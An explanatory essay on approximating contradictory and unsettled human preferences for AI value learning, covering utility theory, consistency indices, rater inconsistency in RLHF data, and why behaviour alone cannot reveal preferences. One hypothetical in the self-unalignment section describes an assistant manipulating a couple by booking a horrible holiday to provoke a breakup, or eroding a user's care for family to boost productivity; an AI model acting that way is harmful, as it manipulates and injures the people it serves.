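# Approximating contradictory and uncertain human preferences for an AI to act on

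## What is being approximated, and why an approximation is needed

Value learning tries to have an AI infer what people want from evidence, such as their choices and their answers to questions, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, gives the usual motive in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018). People are unlikely to write down a good goal just by thinking hard, since even small errors can lead to bad results, whereas machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number. In the ambitious version, the AI learns an explicit utility function, which assigns every outcome a number that is higher for preferred outcomes, and then acts to maximize that number. The hope is that it will serve people better than they could serve themselves.

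People mostly don't have preferences that a utility function can represent, although the plan assumes they do. They want things that conflict, they answer the same question differently on different days, and they have never formed a view on much of what a powerful AI could bring about. So the AI has to act on an approximation of their preferences, which could be a ranking, a utility function, a set of these, or a procedure.

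### Preferences, rankings and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses "preference" to mean a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person rates one thing above another. This excludes calling something good, which doesn't compare it with anything, and calling it better for everyone, which isn't relative to a particular person. A person who is indifferent between two things rates them as equally good.

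A person's comparisons between options form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if the person rates A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, they also rate A at least as good as C. A utility function u represents the ranking when u(A) > u(B) exactly if the person prefers A to B, and no such function exists unless both properties hold.

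A preference ranking determines only the order of the utilities. If someone prefers exercise to reading and reading to television, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent that ranking equally well. To make the differences between utilities meaningful, decision theorists look at preferences between lotteries. If the person is indifferent between reading and a fair coin toss between exercise and television, the utility of reading is exactly halfway between the other two. An AI needs these differences because its actions have uncertain results, and the standard rule is to take the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

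### Twenty evenings

Suppose an assistant that plans someone's evenings has watched 20 of them.

| On offer | Chosen | Evenings |
|---|---|---|
| exercise, reading | exercise | 9 |
| reading, television | reading | 9 |
| exercise, reading, television | reading | 1 |
| exercise, television | television | 1 |

These are choice data, a record of which option a person chose from each set of available options. The example is adapted from an abstract one in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015), with figures added. The paper represents each observation as a pair (A, a), where A is the menu and a is the option chosen from it. The share of the data made up by each pair is f(A, a), here 9/20, 9/20, 1/20 and 1/20. The data are "rationalizable" if a single strict ranking places a above every other option in A for every pair that occurs, however rare.

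No ranking passes that test. The person chose exercise over reading on nine evenings and reading over television on nine others, so the only possible ranking is exercise, then reading, then television. Under that ranking, the person should have exercised on both of the remaining evenings, but they chose television over exercise on one and reading on the other, when all three were on offer. Discarding either of these evenings doesn't help. Without the television evening, the choice of reading when exercise was on offer still conflicts with the nine evenings of exercise over reading. Without the evening when all three were on offer, the choices run in a circle: exercise over reading, reading over television, television over exercise.

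We can't tell from the table what the two odd evenings mean. The person may have misjudged how tired they were, may have changed their mind for a night, or may really like television better than exercise.

### Three ways to contradict oneself

Preferences are contradictory when no single ranking can satisfy them. The circle in the table is the clearest case, and a person can reach one through sensible steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a buyer choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the buyer finds the two boxes' other balls equally attractive.

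The best-known argument that such a cycle is irrational is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument works only if every preferred swap is worth some money to her, however much she has already paid, and a real collector might stop.

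Answers can also change with the wording of the question, which psychologists call a framing effect. Someone might refuse to give up an evening's reading for exercise and, on another day, refuse to give up an evening's exercise for reading. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists framing effects among the systematic deviations that a model of a rational chooser with random noise fails to capture. One explanation, held by some authors, is that people construct their overall preferences only when asked. That would make it harder for an AI to learn preferences by asking. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who in 2019 published a research agenda for synthesising one person's preferences, warned that a question can create a preference where none existed, and that longer questioning can create more extreme ones.

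Finally, a preference can conflict with the preferences a person endorses. Armstrong's example is someone who fears flying and wishes they didn't. That wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. This conflict may not appear as a contradiction in choice data, because a traveller who always takes the train is choosing consistently.

*The self-unalignment problem*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the mechanism puts out, what the individual parts want, or what an improved mechanism would put out. An assistant could follow one of these readings and still serve the person badly. If it serves the stated request "help me be more productive at work", it might make the person care less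 about friends, family and sport. If it serves the parts when asked to pick a holiday for a couple, it might simulate years of the person's inner deliberation, conclude that they would rather break up, and book somewhere horrible to provoke the breakup.

### Not knowing, and having nothing to know

The assistant has seen only 20 evenings, and seeing more would reduce its uncertainty about the person. But when the person has no settled view, their preference is undefined, and this creates a second kind of uncertainty that remains however much anyone knows about them.

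The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by how many ways they could be completed. Some can be completed in exactly one way, and are typically incomplete because the person hasn't yet reflected or lacks a fact. Others can be completed in several ways, and nothing determines which the person will end up with. Still others can't be completed at all. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

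*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) applies to AI a test that philosophers use to tell a missing preference from indifference. Suppose a person prefers neither A nor B, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A that they certainly prefer to A. If they considered A and B equally good, they would prefer A+ to B. If they still have no preference between A+ and B, they were not indifferent between A and B, and their preferences are incomplete. Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which costs less, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Making the Lisbon hotel a few euros cheaper may not make the choice any easier.

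Sartre gives a more serious example, a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. In Wang's view, the student would still be torn even if he could predict exactly what each choice would achieve, because he has no fixed rate for trading one value against the other. A minority of philosophers instead hold that the difficulty always comes from not knowing some fact about which option is better. If they are right, every preference that seems undefined is only unknown, and an AI that encounters one should keep trying to find out what it is.

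An AI cannot tell from choice data which of these situations it is in. Wang identifies at least three ways someone might have ended up going to Lisbon: they preferred it, they had no preference and picked arbitrarily, or they started without a preference and formed one by deliberating. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the usual way of collecting data makes the data even harder to interpret, because the comparisons developers use to align AI systems generally force people to pick an option and don't let them answer that the two are incomparable. This can make a fully rational person look imperfectly rational. Developers could add an "incomparable" button, but Wang doubts that respondents could reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. The small-improvement test is easier for respondents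 because it uses only ordinary comparisons, though it must allow "no preference" as an answer.

### Why the record cannot be the goal

One reason an AI can't simply act on the record as it stands is that the recorded preferences conflict. The cycle leaves no best option, since each of the three activities is beaten by another. An assistant could avoid this problem by imitating the person's choice from each menu, but it would then choose television over exercise every time because the person did so on one evening.

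The record of 20 evenings also contains nothing directly about new choices, such as an invitation to dinner. A longer list would not fix this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the extreme case, a list of comparisons between whole possible histories of the universe, and conclude that it would take up enormous space and still give little or no guidance in a novel choice. A utility function extends to new cases because it is compact, but one that fits the data closely may still not be sensible. Their example is a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that values apples above oranges can explain the purchases. So can one that gives a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases, but it would be useless on the next shopping trip.

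So something has to replace the record, and two gaps separate a person's preferences from a usable replacement. The definition gap is between the person's messy preferences and an idealised account of what they want. The computation gap is between that account and something a machine can work out. Shah makes this distinction when he treats ambitious value learning as a proposal for defining the behaviour people want from an AI. He allows hopelessly impractical schemes for that purpose and sets aside the problem of computing the behaviour.

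Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, isolated the definition gap in what he called the easy goal inference problem. In this problem, an AI has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that human wants. Christiano judged the problem wide open even with these allowances. He reasoned that to do better than the human, the AI must discard the part of the human's behaviour that is mistaken. A perfectly accurate model of behaviour does not show which part that is, so it only lets the AI mimic the human. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a bias towards simple explanations does not fix this. For the 20 evenings, the lookup table would list the person's choice on every conceivable evening but would not show whether the television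 evening was a mistake.

Christiano grants that the task is manageable in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people are approximately rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. He doubts that it is manageable for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might produce an answer, but he thinks it is much more likely to lead to the conclusion that the question wasn't well defined.

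Armstrong states the task more constructively. He wants a way to weight the many small preferences in a person's mental models and combine them into one utility function that is adequate rather than elegant. He expects the version a real AI could compute to differ from the ideal in many formal respects, yet to lead to a world that scores highly by the ideal. He argues that people can see that ending all meaningful human contact because it is sometimes painful would be a failure, so a very intelligent AI should see it too, though he advises care with arguments of this type. The argument also covers only the gap between the ideal and what an AI can compute. As a reader observed in the discussion of the agenda, it holds only if the idealised definition was a good one, because an AI that faithfully approximates a bad definition reproduces its flaws.

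The computation gap is real even in small cases. Three activities allow 6 rankings, which anyone can check by hand. Ten activities allow 3,628,800.

### Whether there are "actual preferences" to check against

People who work on value learning disagree about whether there is anything to approximate. A commenter on Armstrong's agenda argued that humans are clusters of atoms, which have preferences only under some simplified model of them. On this view, once designers have fixed a learning procedure and a model of the human, there are no further "actual preferences" for the AI to check itself against. Armstrong replied more mildly that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that the AI looks for a good approximation that covers the contradictions and uncertainties. He thinks designers construct the resulting utility function, and that it would be dangerous to assume there is a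 true one to discover while no theory offers an effective method of finding it.

In the discussion under his post, Shah defended a minimal sense in which a true utility function exists. In theory, one could rank all possible sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes that sequence optimal. Another participant objected that "best" appeals to a standard nobody can describe independently of their own judgement. The objection has force because Shah's utility function exists only if the ranking does, and whether a person has a single ranking is in dispute. Shah also broadly agreed that a person who hears one convincing moral argument and not another may end up with different life goals.

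We can judge a ranking by counting how many of the choices on the 20 evenings it fails to explain. This does not require knowing what the person's true preferences are, or whether they have any. Apesteguia and Ballester similarly describe the ranking their method selects as the best approximation to the individual's choices. But this standard is only as good as the choices. For the traveller who wishes they could fly, it would give a perfect score to a ranking that puts trains above planes.

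## Measuring how contradictory and how unsettled preferences are

The first practical step is to measure how far a person's choices are from fitting one ranking. If they nearly fit, an AI that acts on the ranking loses little. For someone who contradicts themselves in every third choice, the AI probably needs a different kind of approximation. Economists have measured this kind of inconsistency since the 1970s, mostly with data on how people spend a budget, because they can use prices to calculate how much money a person would have saved by taking an option they passed over.

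### Three indices on one example

*Testing for Rationality* (Dean 2015) compares two shoppers who each have 10 euros a day for two days to spend on two goods, say apples and bread rolls.

| | First shopper | Second shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: apples cost 2, rolls cost 2 | 1 apple, 4 rolls | 2 apples, 3 rolls |
| Day 2: apples cost 3, rolls cost 1 | 3 apples, 1 roll | 3 apples, 1 roll |

Both shoppers contradict themselves. On day 1, the first shopper spent 10 euros on their basket when the day-2 basket would have cost 8, which suggests they prefer the day-1 basket. On day 2, they spent 10 euros on the day-2 basket when the day-1 basket would have cost 7, which suggests the opposite. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain both purchases. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference extends this test to longer records. If a chain of purchases suggests that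 a person likes basket A at least as much as basket B, they must never have bought B when A would have cost less.

Afriat's index measures how much of the budget we must ignore to remove every contradiction. It is the largest fraction e, up to 1, at which the choices are consistent if we count a basket as passed over only when it cost less than e times what the person spent. For the first shopper e is 0.8, so we ignore 20% of the budget. The day-2 basket then no longer counts as passed over on day 1, since it cost exactly 8 euros. For the second shopper e is 0.9, so we ignore 10%, because their day-1 basket would have cost 9 euros on day 2.

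Houtman and Maks's index discards as few choices as possible to make the rest consistent, then counts those that remain. We have to discard one of each shopper's two purchases, so the index gives the shoppers the same score. It doesn't need prices, though, so it is the only one of the three that works for the 20 evenings in the earlier example. There we have to discard both odd evenings, which leaves 18 that fit the ranking of exercise first, then reading, then television.

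The money pump index measures how much money a trader could extract from the person. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the scheme. The trader buys the first shopper's day-1 basket at day-2 prices for 7 euros and sells it to them at day-1 prices for 10. The trader also buys the day-2 basket at day-1 prices for 8 and sells it to them at day-2 prices for 10. This earns 3 + 2 = 5 euros out of the 20 the shopper spends, or 25%. The trader would get 1 + 2 = 3 euros, or 15%, from the second shopper.

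Each index has a weakness. Afriat's index depends only on the worst contradiction, so a person can add any number of equal or smaller ones without changing their score. Houtman and Maks's index treats a near-tie and a large reversal alike, and finding the smallest set of choices to discard can take a very long time when the record is long. The money pump index adds up every step of a cycle. In Dean's example, a cycle has two steps worth $1 each and one worth $10, so the index counts $12, although overturning a single $1 preference would break the cycle.

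A score is also hard to interpret without a benchmark. Someone who chooses from two menus with no option in common can't contradict themselves, so they get a perfect score whatever they choose. Researchers therefore compare real people's scores with those of simulated people who choose at random.

### How consistent people are

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave 1,182 adults in the Netherlands 25 budget decisions each. In every round, the participant divided points between two accounts at a new exchange rate, knowing that only one, picked at random with equal odds, would pay out. The mean Afriat score was 0.881, so on average about 12% of the budget has to be ignored to make a participant's choices consistent. This share was 5.1 percentage points higher for older participants than for younger ones, and 3.3 points higher for low-income participants than for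 high-income ones. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. The researchers took this as evidence that the score captures an ability to decide well that also applies outside the experiment.

However, someone can get a perfect score without having sensible preferences. A participant who puts every point into the same account in all 25 rounds gets a perfect 1, even though in many rounds that account gives fewer points for the money and is no more likely to pay out. Choi and colleagues tested for this by adding a mirror image of each decision, with the two accounts swapped, and the mean score fell to 0.733.

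Children contradict themselves more than adults. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry asked 31 seven-year-olds, 42 eleven-year-olds and 55 adults aged 21 to choose one bundle of two goods from each of 11 menus. Of the seven-year-olds, 74% violated the axiom at least once, compared with 38% of the eleven-year-olds and 35% of the adults. Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the data and found 70 of the 128 participants fully consistent. How the rest rank depends on the index used. By Afriat's index, participant 12 is more consistent than participant 119, because participant 12's choices need a smaller budget adjustment. Houtman and Maks's index reverses the order, because three of participant 12's choices must be removed to make the rest consistent, but only two of participant 119's.

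An AI that measures a person's consistency in one setting may not be able to rely on the result in another. Chen and colleagues matched 24 months of supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables by 1,055 customers with 22 investment decisions each customer made in an experiment. The average Afriat scores were almost the same, 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, and very few simulated random choosers scored above 0.9 in either setting. Yet a person's score in one setting didn't predict their score in the other. Among another 302 customers who did three different tasks in the experiment, scores correlated weakly to moderately across tasks, between 0.25 and 0.41.

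This is hard to reconcile with a single general ability to choose well, although the link to wealth in the Dutch data suggests that the scores have some meaning outside the laboratory. An assistant that found someone consistent about food would still have to check how consistent they are about money.

Collecting more data also makes a contradiction more likely. *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data* (Dembo, 2019) models a person who has a true ranking but sometimes picks an option by mistake. Under fairly general conditions, the probability that such a person's record contains no contradiction falls to zero as the record grows. We therefore learn little from finding that someone is inconsistent, and more from estimating how often they make mistakes. For 47 people in an earlier laboratory study, the paper estimates error rates mostly between 5% and 14.5%. Houtman and Maks's index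 underestimates this rate because many mistakes don't contradict any other choice in the record.

### Whether preferences really cycle

The budget experiments don't settle whether people hold cyclic preferences or hold a ranking and sometimes choose against it by mistake. Amos Tversky, a psychologist, tried to produce cycles in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning and a slightly larger prize than the one before. Participants tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose odds looked almost the same, but the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last. Together, these choices form a cycle. He had picked these participants because they showed signs of the pattern in a first session, so his results don't show how common it is.

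Tversky showed participants each pair of gambles many times and looked at which one they chose more often. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a cycle in these majority choices doesn't require a cyclic preference. Suppose someone has three equally common moods, in which they rank three options as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Each ranking is transitive, but over many trials they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

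Changing moods can explain a cycle only up to a point. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if a person always chooses by some ranking, even one that changes between trials, the proportions of trials on which their choices match each statement can't add up to more than 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2. Someone who followed the cycle 90% of the time on each pair would reach 2.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Regenwetter and his colleagues applied this kind of test to Tversky's data and to other studies designed to provoke cycles, and found much of the data compatible with transitive preferences that vary.

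The evidence for true cycles is therefore weaker than Tversky's paper suggests, but the test can't rule them out. Someone who held a cycle on half of all occasions and the reverse cycle on the other half would choose each option in a pair half the time and pass the test easily.

The dispute matters to an AI mainly because it affects how the AI should model a person. In either case, no single ranking fits all of the person's choices. But the AI could accurately represent the person with three moods as a set of weighted rankings, which would be the wrong model for someone who holds the cycle all at once.

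### Asking the same question twice

A simpler test is to repeat a question exactly. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva did this with choices between lotteries in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). They spaced some repetitions far apart. They asked others in a row, after telling participants that they would see the same question again. A large majority of participants changed their answers in both cases. Forgetting can't explain a change between two consecutive questions, and learning is unlikely to. Some participants even paid a small amount to let a coin toss decide, which suggests that they wanted to randomise. If so, an AI that always picked the option they chose more often would not be giving them what they wanted.

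People can also contradict themselves when only the form of the question changes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic finding on preference reversals, where people choose A over B but rate B higher. An AI that learned from such a person's choices would rank A above B, while one that learned from their ratings would rank B above A.

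The main concern is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict human judgements of AI answers and then train the AI to score well on that model. This training usually assumes that a rater has a stable preference, but few datasets include two answers from the same rater to the same question.

An exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions from their own chat histories. Three days later, ten of them compared the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). They did so in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called that answer "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, we can't distinguish the 58.6% from random choice.

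People can be more consistent than a 68% agreement rate suggests. If a person gives their usual answer with probability p each time, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so if all the questions were equally hard, the rate would fit someone who gives their usual answer four times out of five. The researchers still judged the slight preferences too unreliable and built their reward model only on the strong ones. This gives cleaner data, but the model learns nothing from cases where people are close to indifferent or undecided.

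Ghafouri and colleagues looked at larger datasets, in which raters scored AI answers or the harmfulness of requests on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the same rater's scores for very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, the figure was 35.7% of 673 pairs. But the PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other in four of them, so some of the differences are justified. The three pairs that differed only in wording are a fairer test, and in those, 16.7% of raters' scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

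Developers increasingly use AI models as judges in place of people, but these models can also be inconsistent. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports how often AI judges repeated their verdicts across three runs on MTBench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The most self-consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

### Noise, a change of mind, or two real wants

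We can't tell from any of these numbers whether a contradiction is a slip, a change of mind or two real wants. The two odd evenings in the earlier example count as two discards out of 20 whichever explanation is true. Choi and colleagues list several causes that would lower an Afriat score in the same way: miscalculation, rules of thumb that save effort, and unobserved circumstances that change what the person wants.

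The choices contain some of this information, even though the index doesn't use it. Dean describes two people who each made four choices, at most two of which are consistent with each other, so both people get the same score from Houtman and Maks's index. Two rankings can explain all of the first person's choices, but explaining all of the second person's takes three. Needing two rankings could mean that the person wants different things in different situations. For example, they might prefer an umbrella to a bicycle when it rains and the bicycle when it doesn't. They would then look inconsistent to an observer who has no record of the weather.

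Contradictions can also follow a pattern. In *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016) had participants divide money between themselves and a stranger at 41 different exchange rates. The choices of most participants who contradicted themselves would have been consistent if the rates had been less extreme, and people with identical scores on the usual indices behaved quite differently. Some set of adjusted rates can always make the choices consistent, so the evidence for a pattern is that most adjustments went in the same direction, which random slips wouldn't produce. But the pattern doesn't show whether these people failed to take in the real rates or didn't want to respond to them fully.

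Researchers disagree about what it means when people rating AI answers contradict themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats a second answer to the same question as a check on how committed the rater was to the first, and proposes tying contracts to the rate of agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to this kind of view by pointing out that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks. They examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given clearly different scores to the same answer. In 25 of these, they judged that the rater had no real attitude, as when someone scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In 14, they judged that the rater had formed a preference on the spot. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only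 four cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task. The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, so the counts don't show how often raters contradict themselves. The classification also depends on judgements about what people could reasonably have a preference about.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. If contradictions were only noise, removing the least consistent raters would leave average judgements roughly unchanged. Part of the link between consistency and harm scores may come from the scale, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to disagree with themselves. The less consistent raters may also really be more permissive, in which case removing them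 discards a point of view along with the noise.

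## Deciding which choices are mistakes

An AI must decide that a choice was a mistake before discarding it as noise. If it discards a choice the person meant, it overrides something they wanted, and if it keeps a real mistake, it will keep repeating that mistake for them. As Christiano argued, even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't show which of their choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

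### Why observation isn't enough

They split behaviour into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R, which serves as a utility function here, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner p contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases, and it turns R into a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The AI already knows the whole policy, as with Christiano's lookup table.

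Behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal, because every reward function fits a person's behaviour when paired with some planner. Suppose someone claims that the person cares only about counting blades of grass. A planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the person's policy, π, makes this claim consistent with everything the person does.

That planner is contrived, and we usually avoid contrived explanations by using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as possible. We can apply all three to the person with the 20 evenings, because that person always made the same choice from the same menu.

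| What the person wants | How they choose | What an AI serving this goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every option is worth 0 | By a fixed habit that ignores what they want | Anything |
| What they chose: 1 for the option taken from each menu, 0 for the others | Perfectly | Repeat every choice, including television over exercise |
| To avoid what they chose: −1 for the option taken, 0 for the others | By always taking the worst option | Avoid every choice they made |

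We can get the policy from any pair that fits by feeding R to p, which takes only a little extra code. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Once we have a program for the policy, we can write each explanation in the table with a few more lines, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

Occam's razor also can't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever goal it receives, the two changes cancel out, leaving the behaviour the same and the program barely longer.

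Opposite goals can fit the same choice even when the person is acting sensibly. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house that only four tens would beat. Bob is unlikely to have four tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. In this hand, anything that serves one goal harms the other equally. We could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting behaviour this way already relies on many assumptions.

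### How bad a wrong guess can be

Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best available one under a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on it from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

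max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Comparing a reward function with its opposite shows why. Suppose the possible plans score between 0 and 10 under one reward function, and the AI's plan scores 6, a regret of 4. Under the opposite reward function, the plans score between −10 and 0 and the AI's plan scores −6, a regret of 6. The two regrets add up to 10 whichever plan the AI picks, so at least one is 5 or more. Since the person's behaviour fits both reward functions, the AI can't rule out the one under which its regret is higher.

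This result bounds the worst case but doesn't estimate how likely it is. The simplicity result also depends on the programming language, which determines how long each program is. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the highest number are short, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. They also show that Occam's razor still fails when a program's running time is counted as well as its length.

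They conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, partly because a full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to reproduce such differences.

The theorem also doesn't make inferring preferences hopeless, since people do it all the time and often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and they can't be derived from observation alone. A reader of *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, an online overview of such assumptions, suggested that we understand others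 by simulating them on our own, similar brains, citing as evidence that we find it harder to infer the goals of people whose brains work unusually. An AI's designers would need to supply its assumptions.

### Random noise

The most common assumption is that people choose well apart from random noise. In the standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option a is proportional to exp(β·u(a)), where u(a) is the option's utility and β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks better options. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 2.2 and reading is worth one unit more than television, they choose reading over television nine times out of ten.

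This assumption rules out the person who always picks the worst option, and it has worked well in many applications. It also gives a plausible reading of the 20 evenings. The ranking that explains 18 of them puts exercise above television, so the television evening was probably a mistake.

But this only works for rare mistakes. If the person had chosen television over exercise on nine evenings and regretted it every time, the AI would infer a strong preference for television. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman showed in 2015 that repeated mistakes can mislead an AI in this way, as Armstrong and Mindermann report.

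### One preference with errors, or several preferences

Someone whose choices conflict may also have more than one preference, as with the person who wants an umbrella in the rain and a bicycle otherwise. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, gives a method for telling this apart from error. The method picks the number of rankings k that minimises

k + λ · (the number of choices that the best k rankings leave unexplained)

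The weight λ sets how much evidence we require before adding another ranking. Roughly, we add one only if it explains more than 1/λ choices that we would otherwise call errors.

In Liang's example, a restaurant has ten main dishes. Whether customers prefer easier or more difficult dishes depends on whether frog legs are on the menu, and they also make some errors. The best single ranking explains only 47% of their choices, so an analyst who insisted on one preference would consider them very irrational. Two rankings explain 93%, and a third adds only 3 percentage points, which suggests two preferences plus noise. Explaining every choice would take six rankings.

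A second ranking of reading, then television, then exercise would explain both of the odd evenings among the 20. But if we expect the person to err on one evening in ten, we already expect two errors, so these two choices are not enough evidence for a second ranking.

Liang proves that the method finds the right number of preferences with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grow, if people make few errors and their choices separate the preferences clearly. More exactly, the share of choices that we require each ranking to explain must lie between p and d(1 − p)^K. Here K is the true number of preferences, p is the highest probability of an error, and d is the number of separate groups of K conflicting choices that the data would contain without errors, divided by the total number of choices.

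Since d is at most 1/K, such a share is possible only if the error rate p is small enough. It must be below about 27% with two preferences and no more than about 10% with five. At the error rates Dembo estimated for laboratory participants, an AI with enough data might separate two very different preferences in one person, but often not five.

The method recovers the number of preference rankings more easily than the rankings themselves, because many different sets of rankings lead to the same choices even when there are no errors. Liang shows that an analyst who also knows the context of each choice can sometimes recover the rankings, which is a reason for an assistant to record context such as the weather.

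Liang's method also depends on the normative assumption that inconsistent choices reflect a preference if enough of them fit one ranking. But a bias can produce such choices too. Someone who gives in to the same temptation every Friday, for example, would appear to prefer giving in on Fridays.

### Modelling biases or learning them

Designers can give the AI a model of particular biases. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used such a model to infer a person's biases and preferences together. One bias they modelled was hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value over a short delay and then loses the rest more slowly. A simple version divides the reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days.

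Suppose television is worth 3 immediately and exercise is worth 5 the next day. Tonight, television scores 3 and exercise scores 5/2 = 2.5, so the person watches television. A week ahead, television scores 3/8, about 0.38, and exercise scores 5/9, about 0.56, so the person plans to exercise. An AI that knows about this bias can explain both the plan and the failure to follow it, and can infer that the person values exercise more.

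Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, thought that an automated version of this approach might be the best way to establish preferences. The more of a person's irrationality the AI can model, the more the rest of their behaviour resembles an ideal agent's. However, a list of biases will never be complete, and designers must also decide what counts as a bias. In the example, they assume that the plan shows what the person wants and that the evening in front of the television doesn't. But someone who makes ambitious plans to impress a friend might prefer to watch television.

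An AI could instead learn the biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations across similar tasks. In one version, as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, the planner has many adjustable parameters, starts as noisily rational, and adapts to fit the behaviour of someone who errs systematically. Designers don't have to list the biases, but they still start from an assumption about people. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* explains that without such an assumption, the AI would be likely to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

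### Looking inside the person

The theorem covers only what people do. Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and an AI that could see how they reach their decisions might tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with two short programs for Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see that the first is meant to win and the second to lose.

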